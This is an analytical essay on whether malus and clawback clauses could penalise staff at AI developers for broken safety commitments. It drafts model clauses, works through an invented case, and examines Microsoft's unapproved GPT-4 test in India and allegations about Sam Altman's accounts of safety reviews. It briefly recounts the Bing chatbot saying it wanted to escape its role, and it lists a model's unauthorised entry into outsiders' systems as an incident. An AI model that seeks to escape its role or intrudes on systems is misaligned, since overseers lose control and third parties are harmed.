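# Would reported breaches of AI developers' safety commitments have triggered pay penalties?

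## Pay penalties and AI developers' safety promises

A pay penalty is a reduction of an employee's pay because of a failure at work. Large British banks must be able to impose one on senior staff, even when the failure comes to light long after the bonus was paid. AI developers, the companies that build models such as GPT and Claude, have no equivalent rule for safety failures. But they have made many safety promises, such as testing new models for dangerous abilities and publishing the results. Journalists, watchdog groups and the companies themselves have since described cases in which a developer may have broken these promises. Whether a pay clause would have reduced anyone's pay in those cases depends on how a company can take pay back and on exactly what the developers promised.

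### How a company takes pay back

Senior staff at technology companies receive much of their pay in shares or in options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. The company typically awards the shares or options on one day and delivers them in instalments over several years, as long as the employee stays. This is called deferred pay. An instalment vests on the day the employee comes to own it.

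Malus means cancelling deferred pay after the company has awarded it but before it vests. Clawback means recovering pay after it has vested or the company has paid it out. People often use the two words interchangeably, but the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Remuneration* (2025), the official guidance for British banks, defines them separately. An example with made-up numbers shows why the distinction matters.

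Suppose an employee receives 4,800 shares, of which 1,200 vest after one year and 100 vest each month for the next three years. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic's finance chief received options on the same timetable in 2024. In month 18, the employee releases a model without a review that the company's rules required. What the company can take from her depends on when it discovers that she skipped the review.

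| Company finds out in | Shares open to malus | Shares open only to clawback |
|---|---|---|
| Month 18 | 3,000 | 1,800 |
| Month 30 | 1,800 | 3,000 |
| Month 48 or later | 0 | 4,800 |

After a year's delay, malus no longer applies to 1,200 of her shares, and after four years it applies to none. Clawback is still possible but much harder, because by then she may have sold the shares, paid tax on them and left the company. The company would have to ask for the money back and perhaps sue for it. Clawback is also available only during the look-back period, the time after an award or payment when the company can still impose a penalty. If she resigns in month 30, she will normally lose her unvested shares anyway, so malus would not add to her loss.

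The Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks, expects a bank to freeze vesting for anyone under an investigation that could end in a penalty. In the example, a freeze would keep 100 shares a month unvested, and so open to malus, while the company investigated. The Authority also expects banks to state in contracts that bonuses are conditional, so that employees know in advance what they could lose.

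Under its guidance, a material failure of risk management can justify a penalty even if the bank lost no money. Banks should also consider penalties for staff who knew of a failure, or should have known, and did too little about it, and for senior people whose role makes them accountable. Both points matter for AI because a company can release a poorly tested model without visible harm, and the person who carries out the release may have had little say in the decision.

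### What the developers have promised, and who can hold them to it

Some of the promises are internal rules. A company may require a committee to review a model before release, or it may agree on such a rule with a partner, as Microsoft and OpenAI did when they set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review frontier models (the most capable ones of their day). Outsiders usually cannot enforce these rules. Managers can discipline an employee who skips the review, but they may also ignore the breach, and the public may never hear of it. Internal rules have a great advantage for a pay clause, though, because a breach depends only on whether the committee approved the release, provided that the rule makes clear which releases need approval.

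The promises to the White House were far more public and much vaguer. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the US government. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), to protect model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft, and to report publicly on what their models can do and how safe they are.

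Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that voluntary commitments of this kind carry no penalty for non-compliance, and that the White House set up no mechanism to monitor the companies. They also had trouble deciding what would count as keeping the promises. One commitment, for example, includes the phrase "empowering trust and safety teams", and a pay committee would struggle to decide whether a company had done that. The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence from each of the 16 companies up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average for the security of model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

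Those zeros do not necessarily indicate breaches, because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had disclosed about themselves, and the companies had promised disclosure only in the commitment on public reporting. A company with excellent security that disclosed nothing about it would score zero. The promises also did not cover every model. The July 2023 text applied only to models more powerful overall than any the industry had yet released, while the September version set the threshold at the company's own best model. A developer slightly behind its rivals could therefore release its strongest model to date without having any obligations under the July text.

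At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen organisations from several countries had agreed to. The text, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is more demanding than the White House list. Signatories promised to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, to publish a safety framework by the next summit, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. But the commitments are expressly voluntary. Signatories could change their approach as long as they explained the change publicly, and neither government took on a power to punish anyone.

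In one clause of the Seoul commitments, signatories promised to develop "internal accountability and governance frameworks" and to assign roles and responsibilities for keeping the other commitments. A company that took this seriously would at least know who was responsible for each promise, which it would need to know before it could apply a pay penalty. The clause does not specify what should happen to someone who fails in that role.

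The safety frameworks are company policies addressed to the public. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research organisation that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with such a policy as of December 2025. Most of the policies rely on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments", which require a developer to take a given step if tests show that a model has reached a given level of dangerous ability. OpenAI's policy had a "High" threshold, which a model could reach by helping novices to make known biological weapons. OpenAI promised not to deploy a model that reached this threshold until safeguards had sufficiently minimised the risk. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve had provisions for updating the policy,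 so developers can change their own commitments.

Until recently, nobody outside the companies could enforce these policies either. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty from a developer that breaks its own framework. This seems to me the firmest legal basis for any of these promises, but the company pays the penalty, and the law leaves it to the company whether any individual bears part of the cost.

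The newest promises are even looser. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that the company would embed outside evaluators to report incidents and track its safety practices. Within hours, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on X that OpenAI would do the same, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Both men made their pledges to the public at large, and no outside body has an obvious right to enforce them.

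### Existing links between pay and safety

Searches up to late October 2026 found no AI developer with a published policy of cancelling or recovering pay after a broken safety commitment, and no detailed public proposal for one. Companies seldom publish the full terms of their share awards, so a private clause may exist. A safety framework would be a natural place to announce such a policy. METR identified nine elements that recur across the twelve frameworks. One is accountability, which METR defines as internal and external oversight. Pay is not among the nine, though a list of common elements could omit something that only one company does.

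Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public has revealed some terms of its executives' awards. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* reports that the 2026 awards depend on continued service and on a performance condition, which is that the registration statement for the share sale takes effect. That gives executives a reason to complete the listing. The press accounts mention no safety condition, but this is weak evidence that none exists, since a short news story can easily leave out a clause from a long prospectus.

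Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a different safeguard, a Long-Term Benefit Trust of "financially disinterested trustees" who can elect and remove a majority of the board. The trust is meant to give power to people who do not profit from the company's growth. A pay penalty instead leaves the financial interest in place and puts part of it at risk.

Vox reported in May 2024 that departing OpenAI staff had to accept nondisclosure and non-disparagement provisions or risk losing all their vested equity, terms whose purpose was unrelated to safety. According to The Hindu's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman apologises for employee exit conditions*, Altman acknowledged that a provision on cancelling equity had existed, said that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity, and promised to fix the paperwork. He also said that he had not known about the provision and should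 have. The episode is an awkward precedent for supporters of clawback. It suggests that an AI developer can write very broad recovery terms when it wants to, and that employees have good reason to ask what a new clause might be used to punish.

People who work on AI risk have also debated whether to pay safety evaluators in cash instead of shares. An evaluator who holds shares may lose a lot of money by recommending that the company delay a model, and cash would remove that conflict of interest. Some object that a warning is more convincing when it costs the person who gives it, and that colleagues will more readily trust evaluators who are paid on ordinary terms. Supporters of cash reply that a company should act on the evidence of danger, whatever the evaluator stood to lose. The case for cash looks stronger for people whose only job is to judge risk. However, it is hard to combine with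 pay penalties, because someone who receives only a monthly salary has no deferred pay for malus to cancel.

### What past episodes can test

No pay-penalty clause of this kind is in force, so the available evidence is what has already happened. Most clauses drafted in the abstract sound reasonable, but they can cover too little or too much. A clause that penalises anyone who releases a model without the required sign-off would not apply to a manager who obtained the sign-off after cutting the tests from months to days, even if outsiders regarded that as the worse failure. If a clause penalised every late safety document, an employee could lose shares because a web page went up two days after the model did. Real episodes reveal both kinds of mistake, as well as complications that a drafter would be unlikely to invent, such as a promise with no clear deadline or a decision that nobody in particular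 seems to have made.

None of the people involved worked under a clause of this kind, so their conduct is not evidence of whether the threat of losing pay would have changed it. They might have tested more carefully, but they might also have collected more signatures, put less in writing or pressed the company to promise less. A company would probably publish fewer deadlines if it expected missed ones to reduce its executives' pay.

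The public record is also incomplete. Outsiders know of these episodes because someone talked, a watchdog checked or the company disclosed something, so the sample excludes failures that stayed secret. Many of the accounts are allegations that the company disputes. A real pay committee would have internal records, and under the Prudential Regulation Authority's guidance it would have to let the person under investigation respond. It could also use its judgement, because the Authority wants a bank's list of triggering events to be "indicative and non-exhaustive" and lets the committee add to it. We can therefore use a past episode to check whether a clause's wording would have allowed a penalty, but it is much harder to know whether a committee of directors would have imposed one on their own chief executive.

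## How to test an episode against a trigger

To test past episodes, we need clauses with exact wording, and no AI developer is known to have published any. But British banks and companies on US stock exchanges already have to recover pay in some circumstances, and US prosecutors have rewarded companies for doing so. The five clauses below adapt those rules to AI safety. They are only for testing. No company or regulator has adopted them, and a lawyer would want to add much more before anyone signed one.

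### What the existing rules cover

The British rules apply to "material risk takers", employees whose work has a material effect on a bank's risks. Under the rulebook of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), a bank should reduce their unvested pay in at least three situations: when there is reasonable evidence that the employee misbehaved or made a material error, when the bank or business unit suffers a material downturn in its financial performance, and when it suffers a material failure of risk management. After misbehaviour, a material error or a material failure of risk management, the bank must also make "all reasonable efforts" to recover an appropriate amount of vested pay, even from people who have left. Poor financial performance is not a listed ground for this recovery, known as clawback.

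The current guidance replaced a statement that covered only malus. There, the PRA (2013) had already told banks not to limit penalties to employees "directly culpable of malfeasance".

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote a stricter but much narrower rule. Under Rule 10D-1, which appears in the SEC's *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation* (2022), a listed company that has to restate (correct) its accounts because of a material error must recover pay from its executive officers. Officers must repay even if they had no part in the error and nobody did anything wrong, on the reasoning that they would not have received the money if the accounts had been right. The company recovers the difference between what each officer received and what the corrected accounts would have given him, going back three financial years. The exchanges' versions of the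 rule cover pay for periods ending on or after 2 October 2023, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Approves NYSE and Nasdaq Listing Standards Requiring Nearly All Listed Companies* (2023). An older, milder US law requires repayment only from the chief executive and the finance chief, and only if misconduct led to the restatement.

An AI developer could not copy Rule 10D-1 unchanged. The rule covers only pay that depends on a financial measure, such as profit or the share price, so it would miss shares that vest because the employee stays. It also relies on calculating what an executive would have earned on the correct profit figure, and nobody can calculate what she would have earned if the company had published a safety document on time. A safety clause that doesn't require fault therefore has to take a fixed share of pay, and any figure will be somewhat arbitrary.

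*The Criminal Division's Pilot Program Regarding Compensation Incentives and Clawbacks* (US Department of Justice, 2023) offered companies facing criminal fines a discount for recovering pay. Suppose a company owes a $50 million fine and sets out to recover $4 million in bonuses. It pays $46 million at first. If it recovers the $4 million, it keeps the money and owes nothing more. If it tries in good faith and recovers nothing, prosecutors can still take up to $1 million off the fine. The discount covered pay from employees who took part in the wrongdoing and from supervisors who "knew of, or were willfully blind to" it. Willfully blind supervisors are those who deliberately avoided finding out.

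Halfway through the three-year programme, three companies had received a discount, according to the Department of Justice's *Corporate Enforcement Note*. All three had withheld future bonuses, and none had clawed back a bonus already paid. It is unclear whether the programme still exists. In March 2026, as the programme's term ran out, the Department announced a single policy for corporate criminal cases. This policy supersedes the separate policies of the Department's components, according to Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026) traces that statement to the accompanying press release. The programme's 2023 text is still useful as a model for drafting.

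### Five model clauses

In the clauses below, "reducing pay" means malus or clawback. The "pay committee" is a group of directors who have no management job at the company.

| Trigger | Model clause | Closest existing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The company may reduce the pay of anyone who deploys a model, or orders its deployment, without a sign-off that the company's own rules required. | Prudential Regulation Authority: misbehaviour or material error |
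| Publication | If the company does not publish a promised safety document by the time it promised, it must reduce the pay of the executive responsible for the document by a fixed share. | SEC: recovery without fault |
| Misstatement | The company may reduce the pay of anyone who gives the board, a regulator or the public a materially false account of safety compliance. It may also reduce the pay of a supervisor who knew of the falsehood or was wilfully blind to it. | Department of Justice: wrongdoers and the supervisors who knew |
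| Risk-management | If the pay committee judges that there was a material failure of risk management, it may reduce the pay of anyone responsible through conduct or role, even if no harm followed. | Prudential Regulation Authority: material failure of risk management |
| Incident | After an event on a list fixed in advance, the company must reduce the pay of every executive officer by a fixed share, whether or not anyone was at fault. | SEC: recovery without fault |

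The risk-management clause is almost a direct copy of the bank rule. The approval clause is narrower than the bank rule on misbehaviour and error, because it covers a single act. The approval clause also resembles part of the Prudential Regulation Authority's list of material risk takers, which includes anyone with authority to approve or veto new products and any voting member of a committee with that authority. Members of an AI developer's release committee do much the same job.

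The misstatement clause borrows its scope from the Justice Department and its subject from securities law, which has long held companies responsible for false statements to investors. The clause does not require intent, so it covers an employee who passes on a false figure she believes is true. Because it uses the word "may", the company can choose not to penalize her.

The publication and incident clauses have the least precedent. I found no existing rule that cuts pay for a late safety document or after an AI incident, so both clauses borrow from the SEC only the idea that an executive can lose pay without being at fault. The SEC's main justification does not apply to them, because an officer who repays under Rule 10D-1 returns money that he received by mistake. An executive whose safety document came out late earned her pay in the ordinary sense, so taking some of it is a punishment or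 an incentive. A supporter could point to a secondary benefit that the SEC expected, that officers would take more care to prevent accidental errors if they stood to lose money over them.

Whether an episode triggers the incident clause also depends heavily on which incidents the clause lists. The list used for testing contains the theft of a model's weights, a model's unauthorised entry into an outsider's computer system, and a death or serious injury that a model helped to cause. Anyone who writes such a list after a famous accident will include that accident, so the clause will look better in hindsight than it would have to a drafter a few years earlier.

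Whether a clause applies depends on six questions. It helps to ask them in order, because a "no" to an early one often makes the rest unnecessary.

### What exactly did the company promise, and was the promise in force?

A clause can enforce a developer's internal rules or its public promises. Internal rules are usually more precise, but managers who want to release a model quickly may be able to waive a rule or rewrite it the day before. A public promise is harder to withdraw quietly, and customers and governments may have relied on it. The approval clause uses internal rules because only they specify who must sign. The publication clause uses public promises because a late document matters mainly to the people expecting it.

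We also need to know who made the promise. A safety framework that the board adopted is clearly the company's promise, but a chief executive's remark in an interview may not be. If the clause covered only formal documents, employees would know what they had to comply with, but the company could make its boldest promises in interviews and on social media without putting anyone's pay at risk. A reasonable compromise is to count an informal promise if the company later repeated it in writing or acted as though it were bound. Habit alone should not count as a promise, so a developer that published a system card with each of its last five models would not be committed to publishing one with the sixth.

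Companies revise their policies, so the right text is the one in force on the day of the conduct. Otherwise a company could excuse a breach by changing the rule afterwards, or punish an employee under a rule that did not yet exist. The commitment must also cover the model in question.

### What do we know, and on what evidence?

The Prudential Regulation Authority asks for "reasonable evidence" of misbehaviour or error, so a bank does not have to wait for a court or a regulator. Under Rule 10D-1, the relevant date is the day the board concludes, "or reasonably should have concluded", that the accounts need correcting, unless a court or regulator orders a correction earlier. Without the words "reasonably should have", directors could postpone a penalty by declining to look at the problem.

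An AI developer could wait for an official finding before imposing a penalty. This would protect employees from rumours and give the company solid grounds for the penalty if someone sued. However, few authorities have had the power to rule on AI safety promises, though California's SB 53 may lead to some findings. A clause that required an official finding would rarely apply, and by the time it did, most of the relevant shares might have vested.

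Documents are the next best evidence. An email or a signed approval form can show what someone wrote and when, if it is authentic and complete. It is weaker evidence of what the writer meant or what colleagues told her in conversation. A company's own admission is also strong evidence because companies rarely admit to failures that did not happen, although they may understate them or blame a junior employee.

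Sworn testimony carries more weight than an interview because a witness who lies under oath risks prosecution. It is still one person's account, often from someone with a grievance or a position to defend, and it becomes much more persuasive after the other side has questioned the witness or a document has confirmed it. Anonymous press reports are the weakest of these sources because the accused employee cannot question the people who supplied the story. Even if a careful newspaper checked it with several people, they may all have heard it from the same colleague.

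A credible anonymous report should be enough to open an investigation and freeze vesting, as banks do, because a freeze takes nothing away permanently. A penalty should require a document, an admission, an official finding, or testimony with some independent support. This standard separates the episodes where a committee could have imposed a penalty based on the public record from those where it could only have opened an investigation and frozen vesting.

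### Does the conduct fall within the words?

A trigger can be a clear rule, which leaves little to argue about, or it can leave the decision to a committee's judgement. The SEC deliberately limited directors' discretion. A company can decline to recover pay only in a few cases, such as when outside help would cost more than the sum at stake. Limiting discretion makes it harder for directors to spare a chief executive they like, and it gives employees fair warning.

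But a manager can comply with a bright-line rule while defeating its purpose, for example by putting pressure on the person who signs. The PRA seems to have had this sort of behaviour in mind in 2013, when it asked banks to follow its rules on adjusting pay "in their spirit as well as to the letter". A clause based on judgement can penalise the manager who applied the pressure. The drawbacks are uncertainty for employees and a real risk that directors will never judge their own colleagues harshly.

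Even a clear-cut rule needs defined terms. "Deploy" could mean giving a model to the company's own staff, to a thousand test customers or to the whole public. If a developer promises a system card "at release" and then opens a preview to everyone, whether the card is late may depend on whether a preview counts as a release. Courts often read an ambiguous contract term against the party that wrote it, which here is the company, so a doubtful case should usually end without a penalty under the clauses that depend on exact wording, though the committee could still consider the risk-management clause.

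### Was it material?

Something is material if it is important enough to matter to a decision, which in securities law means an investor's decision. In a statement on Rule 10D-1, Crenshaw (2022), then an SEC commissioner, cited staff guidance on materiality that focuses on the "reasonable investor". For a false account of safety compliance, the closest equivalent is a reasonable director deciding whether to release a model. The test is then whether she would have delayed the release or asked for more safeguards if she had known the truth.

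The test should be based on a reasonable director rather than the actual directors. A board that cared nothing for safety would have released the model regardless of the model's test results, so no falsehood could be material to that board's decision. The test is vulnerable to hindsight, because almost any missing fact looks decisive after a harmful incident but would look minor after a year without one.

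Small failures can also add up. Under Rule 10D-1, a company must restate its accounts for an old error that was minor at the time if correcting it now, or leaving it uncorrected, would materially distort the current accounts. A developer that skips one minor test with each release could reach a similar position. No single omission would have changed a decision, but by the tenth model nobody would know how the system behaves in the untested area.

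The model clauses treat materiality differently. The misstatement and risk-management clauses expressly require it. The incident clause has no separate materiality requirement because it lists only serious events. The approval clause omits materiality because sign-offs are meant to stop managers from deciding for themselves that a review would be a formality. The publication clause also omits it. A grace period of a week or two would spare people whose documents were only slightly late, but everyone would then treat the end of that period as the deadline.

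Materiality determines whether a penalty is possible, not its size. The Prudential Regulation Authority's factors for setting the amount at banks include fines, financial losses, harm to customers, damage to reputation and disruption to services. Most of these would be close to zero after a release that did no visible harm, so a committee that applied the list mechanically would find a breach and then impose a trivial penalty.

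### Who decided, knew or should have known?

The three sets of rules can lead to different outcomes for the same person. Suppose a vice-president's team skipped a safety test and mentioned it in a weekly report that she never opened. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's guidance, a bank would consider reducing her pay because it could reasonably have expected her to know. Under the Department of Justice's programme, she would probably keep her pay unless she had avoided the report on purpose. Under Rule 10D-1, her knowledge is irrelevant, and the outcome depends on whether she is an executive officer, which she is if she runs a principal business unit or makes significant policy.

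Testing what a person knew is the fairest approach but the easiest to escape, because senior people can arrange not to hear bad news. Rules based on role prevent this but can punish someone who did everything right. In practice, companies seem to err towards sparing senior people. According to A&O Shearman's *UK regulatory reform emphasising individual accountability through remuneration*, the Prudential Regulation Authority found that in 80% of the risk events for which banks applied malus to some employees, no senior manager lost pay. We do not know how many of those managers deserved a penalty. The Authority thought the problem serious enough to add a rule, and banks must now consider adjusting an employee's pay whenever their role or seniority makes it reasonable to hold them responsible.

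When a whole department fails, the Authority's guidance allows a bank to cut the bonus pool for a business unit or the entire firm. The bank then doesn't have to identify a single culprit, but people who objected also lose money, and a safety clause should protect them. The bank guidance is aimed at people who did too little about a failure, so someone who raised the alarm and lost the argument has a good defence. The Justice Department warned that a company might be acting in bad faith if it tried to recover pay only from whistleblowers.

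### Was pay still within reach?

How long a company has to recover pay depends on the length of the look-back period and when it starts. For most senior bank staff, the Prudential Regulation Authority requires at least seven years from the date of the award, and a bank can extend this to ten for senior managers during an investigation. A bonus awarded in January 2024 therefore stays open to clawback until at least January 2031. Under Rule 10D-1, the period instead runs back from the decision to restate the accounts, so a board that concludes in June 2028 that it must restate them recovers excess pay for 2025, 2026 and 2027. A long period suits failures that take years to emerge, but employees may have to repay large sums that they have already spent.

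Banks can take the penalty from pay for a year other than the year of the failure. The Authority expects them to use whatever adjustable pay the person still has. This makes malus easier to apply, because a manager who broke a rule in 2023 may have no unvested shares left from that year but plenty from 2025. Banks must also defer at least 40% of a senior employee's bonus for at least four years, so there is usually some pay to cancel.

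Employees can try to pass the loss to someone else. The British rules forbid bank staff from insuring themselves against a penalty, and the SEC forbids companies from compensating officers for one. A new employer can also undo malus by replacing the shares a recruit lost by resigning. When one British bank does this for a recruit from another, it must agree to reduce the replacement award if the old bank finds that it would have imposed a penalty. AI developers compete hard for the same people and have no such arrangement.

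For past episodes, the date the public learned the facts is often the only one available. The company may have known months or years earlier, when more of the shares were unvested. A calculation from the public date therefore gives the minimum that malus could have reached, assuming the person received no new shares in the meantime.

### One invented episode under all five clauses

Larkfield is an invented AI developer. Its internal rules require a safety committee of managers to approve every new model before customers can use it, and its published framework promises a system card on the day of release. The product chief cuts the testing period from six weeks to nine days to beat a rival. The head of testing tells the safety committee in a written summary that her team has completed all twelve planned tests. The team has completed only ten, and the other two would have measured whether the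 model can help people break into computers.

The committee approves the model on 3 March, and Larkfield releases it on 5 March. The head of testing wrote the system card, which appears on 19 March and repeats the claim about twelve tests. In September a newspaper reports the truth, citing three unnamed employees, and in November Larkfield publishes an internal review that confirms the story. The review finds no sign that the model caused any harm.

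| Trigger | Does it apply? | Whose pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | No | Nobody's |
| Publication | Yes, the card was 14 days late | The executive responsible for the card |
| Misstatement | Yes, for the card but not for the summary | The head of testing, and the product chief if he supervised her and knew |
| Risk-management | Probably, if the pay committee agrees | The product chief, the head of testing and perhaps the chief executive |
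| Incident | No | Nobody's |

The approval clause does not apply because Larkfield had the sign-off its rules required, even though the committee gave it based on false information. A drafter could require an "informed" sign-off, but the pay committee would then have to decide how much information was enough, so the clause would no longer be a bright-line test.

The misstatement clause has a similar gap. The false summary led directly to the release, but the clause doesn't cover it because it went to a committee of managers, not to the board, a regulator or the public. The clause does cover the same false claim in the system card, although by then the model had been in use for two weeks. The claim is probably material, since a reasonable director would have wanted to see the results of the missing tests. If a junior colleague had assured the head of testing that all twelve were complete,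 the clause would still apply, and the company would have to decide whether she should have checked.

Suppose Larkfield's communications chief is responsible for publishing system cards and spent the two-week delay asking the testing team for the text. The publication clause automatically takes a fixed share of her pay but nothing from the product chief, whose rush probably caused the delay. Only the risk-management clause clearly applies to him, and the directors must be willing to use it.

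The September article would justify a freeze on vesting, and the November review would justify a penalty. If the product chief resigned in October, he would have lost his unvested shares anyway, and his new employer might have replaced them. Larkfield could then only try to claw back shares that had already vested.

Small changes to the story would reverse several answers. If the product chief had released the model on 2 March, a day before the committee voted, the approval clause would have applied to him even if the team had completed every test. If thieves had stolen the model's weights in April for reasons unrelated to testing, every executive officer would have lost pay under the incident clause, including a finance chief who did not know about the twelve tests.

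## The GPT-4 test in India and what OpenAI's board was told

In late 2022, Microsoft let Bing users in India try an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 before the two companies' joint safety board had approved it. Microsoft denied this in 2024 and then admitted it. Larkfield's safety committee, by contrast, voted before customers could use the model. Former directors and executives of OpenAI have accused its chief executive, Sam Altman, of giving false accounts of safety approvals. He reportedly told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three GPT-4 features when it had approved only one. He also allegedly told a senior colleague that a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need approval. Altman has testified that he was not trying to deceive the directors.

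A pay clause could apply to one of these matters but not the others. Microsoft's staff ran the test in India, while the allegations about the features and GPT-4 Turbo concern what Altman said, to whom, and whether it was true.

### What the Deployment Safety Board was for

Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and builds OpenAI's models into its own products, so a new model can reach the public through either company. In a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) said that the two companies set up the processes of their joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) in 2021. The DSB reviews any model above an agreed capability threshold before its first release or "downstream deployment", meaning its use in another product such as a search engine. For the review, staff document how the companies identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. Microsoft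 then runs a separate safety review of the finished product.

OpenAI has said that the DSB will "approve decisions to deploy models above a certain capability threshold". Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan quoted those words in a letter to Altman, published by Senator Warren's office (2024), and asked him what the threshold was. Nearly two years after the test in India, the threshold was evidently still not public, so nobody outside the companies could tell whether a borderline model needed approval. This matters less for GPT-4, because Microsoft listed it among the models that the DSB had reviewed.

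### The test and Microsoft's changing account

Microsoft had been developing a chat feature for Bing under the code name Sydney. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*, the company tested it publicly in India in November 2022, and users complained about its behaviour. One posted a complaint on 23 November, a week before OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

In February 2023 Microsoft announced the new Bing. Within days the chatbot told a *New York Times* columnist, Kevin Roose, that it loved him and wanted to escape its role as a search engine, according to Fortune (2023). Reporters then found the older complaints from India and asked Microsoft about them. The company told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models in India in late 2020". When Digital Trends asked about tests in India and Indonesia between November and January,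 Microsoft replied that Sydney was an old code name for a feature based on earlier models. Both answers may have been accurate about the feature's origins, but neither identified the model that people in India had been using in November 2022.

On 4 June 2024 Roose published an article in which OpenAI insiders criticised the company's approach to safety. It was the first in the press to report that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the DSB's approval. Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw told the newspaper that the tests had not used GPT-4, according to Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet. Microsoft later confirmed that they had.

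Warren and Trahan described both Microsoft's denial and its reversal in their letter of 8 August 2024. They cited Roose's article for both, which suggests that Microsoft changed its account soon after he published. Madhyamam is therefore wrong to place the reversal after an investigation of Altman that Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published in *The New Yorker* in April 2026. The earlier date matters for a pay clause because a committee that first learned the facts in 2026 would have found much less pay still unvested.

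### What Altman reportedly said and left out

An employee took director Tasha McCauley aside as she was leaving a December 2022 meeting of OpenAI's board and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India, according to the *New Yorker* investigation, in a passage reproduced by thezvi in *OpenAI #16*. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, told the magazine that the episode "just was kind of completely ignored".

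The claim about the three features comes from a book by Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter who relied on insiders. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes an extract from the book. In Hagey's account, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one.

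Toner had made a broader version of this accusation herself in May 2024. According to South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*, she said on a podcast that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes. She also said he could always produce an "innocuous-sounding explanation" when directors raised a concern. OpenAI did not respond when Fortune (2024) asked it to comment.

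Sworn testimony supports the claim about GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023. Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, sued the company in 2024 over its change from a nonprofit to a profit-making business, and a federal court in California heard the case in the spring of 2026. On 6 May the jury watched a deposition (sworn evidence recorded before the trial) by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She said Altman had told her the legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go through the DSB. She then checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026) quotes her conclusion that what Kwon was saying and what Altman was saying "were not the same thing". Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (2026) reports that she answered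 "no" when asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth.

Those two reports of Murati's evidence do not name the model. The link to GPT-4 Turbo comes from McCauley's deposition, which the jury saw the next day. According to a trial report on Sarkari Forms, she testified that Altman had been dishonest about the launch of GPT-4 Turbo and had wrongly invoked the legal department.

According to Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. But Molo was asking an expert witness to assume this, so it is an allegation by one side's lawyer. Murati's reported answers concern what Altman told her and do not establish whether the DSB eventually reviewed the model.

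Altman testified on 12 May. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he told the jury, according to MEXC's *Altman denies deception as Musk trial puts OpenAI’s future on the line* (2026). When Molo asked whether he had misled people in business, he replied, "I do not think so," DW reported. These general denials do not cover what he told the directors about the three features, or what he believed the lawyers had decided.

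Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that OpenAI called the lawsuit mainly an attempt by Musk to undermine a competitor of his own AI company. The judge adopted the jury's advisory verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. But Musk had sued over OpenAI's founding purpose and its turn to profit, so a pay committee could not use the verdict to decide whether Altman's statements about the DSB were true.

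### The approval clause at Microsoft

For Microsoft, the test in India looks like a clear case of deployment without a required sign-off, though its lawyers would have some arguments.

They could start with the text of the rule. Microsoft published its description of the DSB in 2023, and the wording that counts, which was in force in November 2022, is not public. However, Microsoft dates the DSB's processes to 2021, and an OpenAI employee was already calling the test a "breach" in December 2022, so people who worked with the rule at the time seem to have understood it to cover what Microsoft did. Microsoft had also helped to write the rule, which made it Microsoft's own in the relevant sense.

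The lawyers could also argue that a test is not a deployment. This would be persuasive if only Microsoft's own engineers had tried the model, but Microsoft gave it to members of the public, who could be misled or upset by its answers just as they could after a full launch. In its 2023 paper, Microsoft also calls the first stage of the Bing launch a "limited release preview", which counts against a narrow reading of deployment. Even a limited release is a release, and the DSB was supposed to review models before their first release.

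Another defence, though not a very convincing one, is that users in India had only an early version of GPT-4, which might have been below the threshold. Nobody outside the companies can rule this out, but Warren and Trahan said Microsoft had admitted using the model "prior to safety approval", which implies that the model needed approval. An early version may also have weaker safeguards than the finished one, which is more reason to review it.

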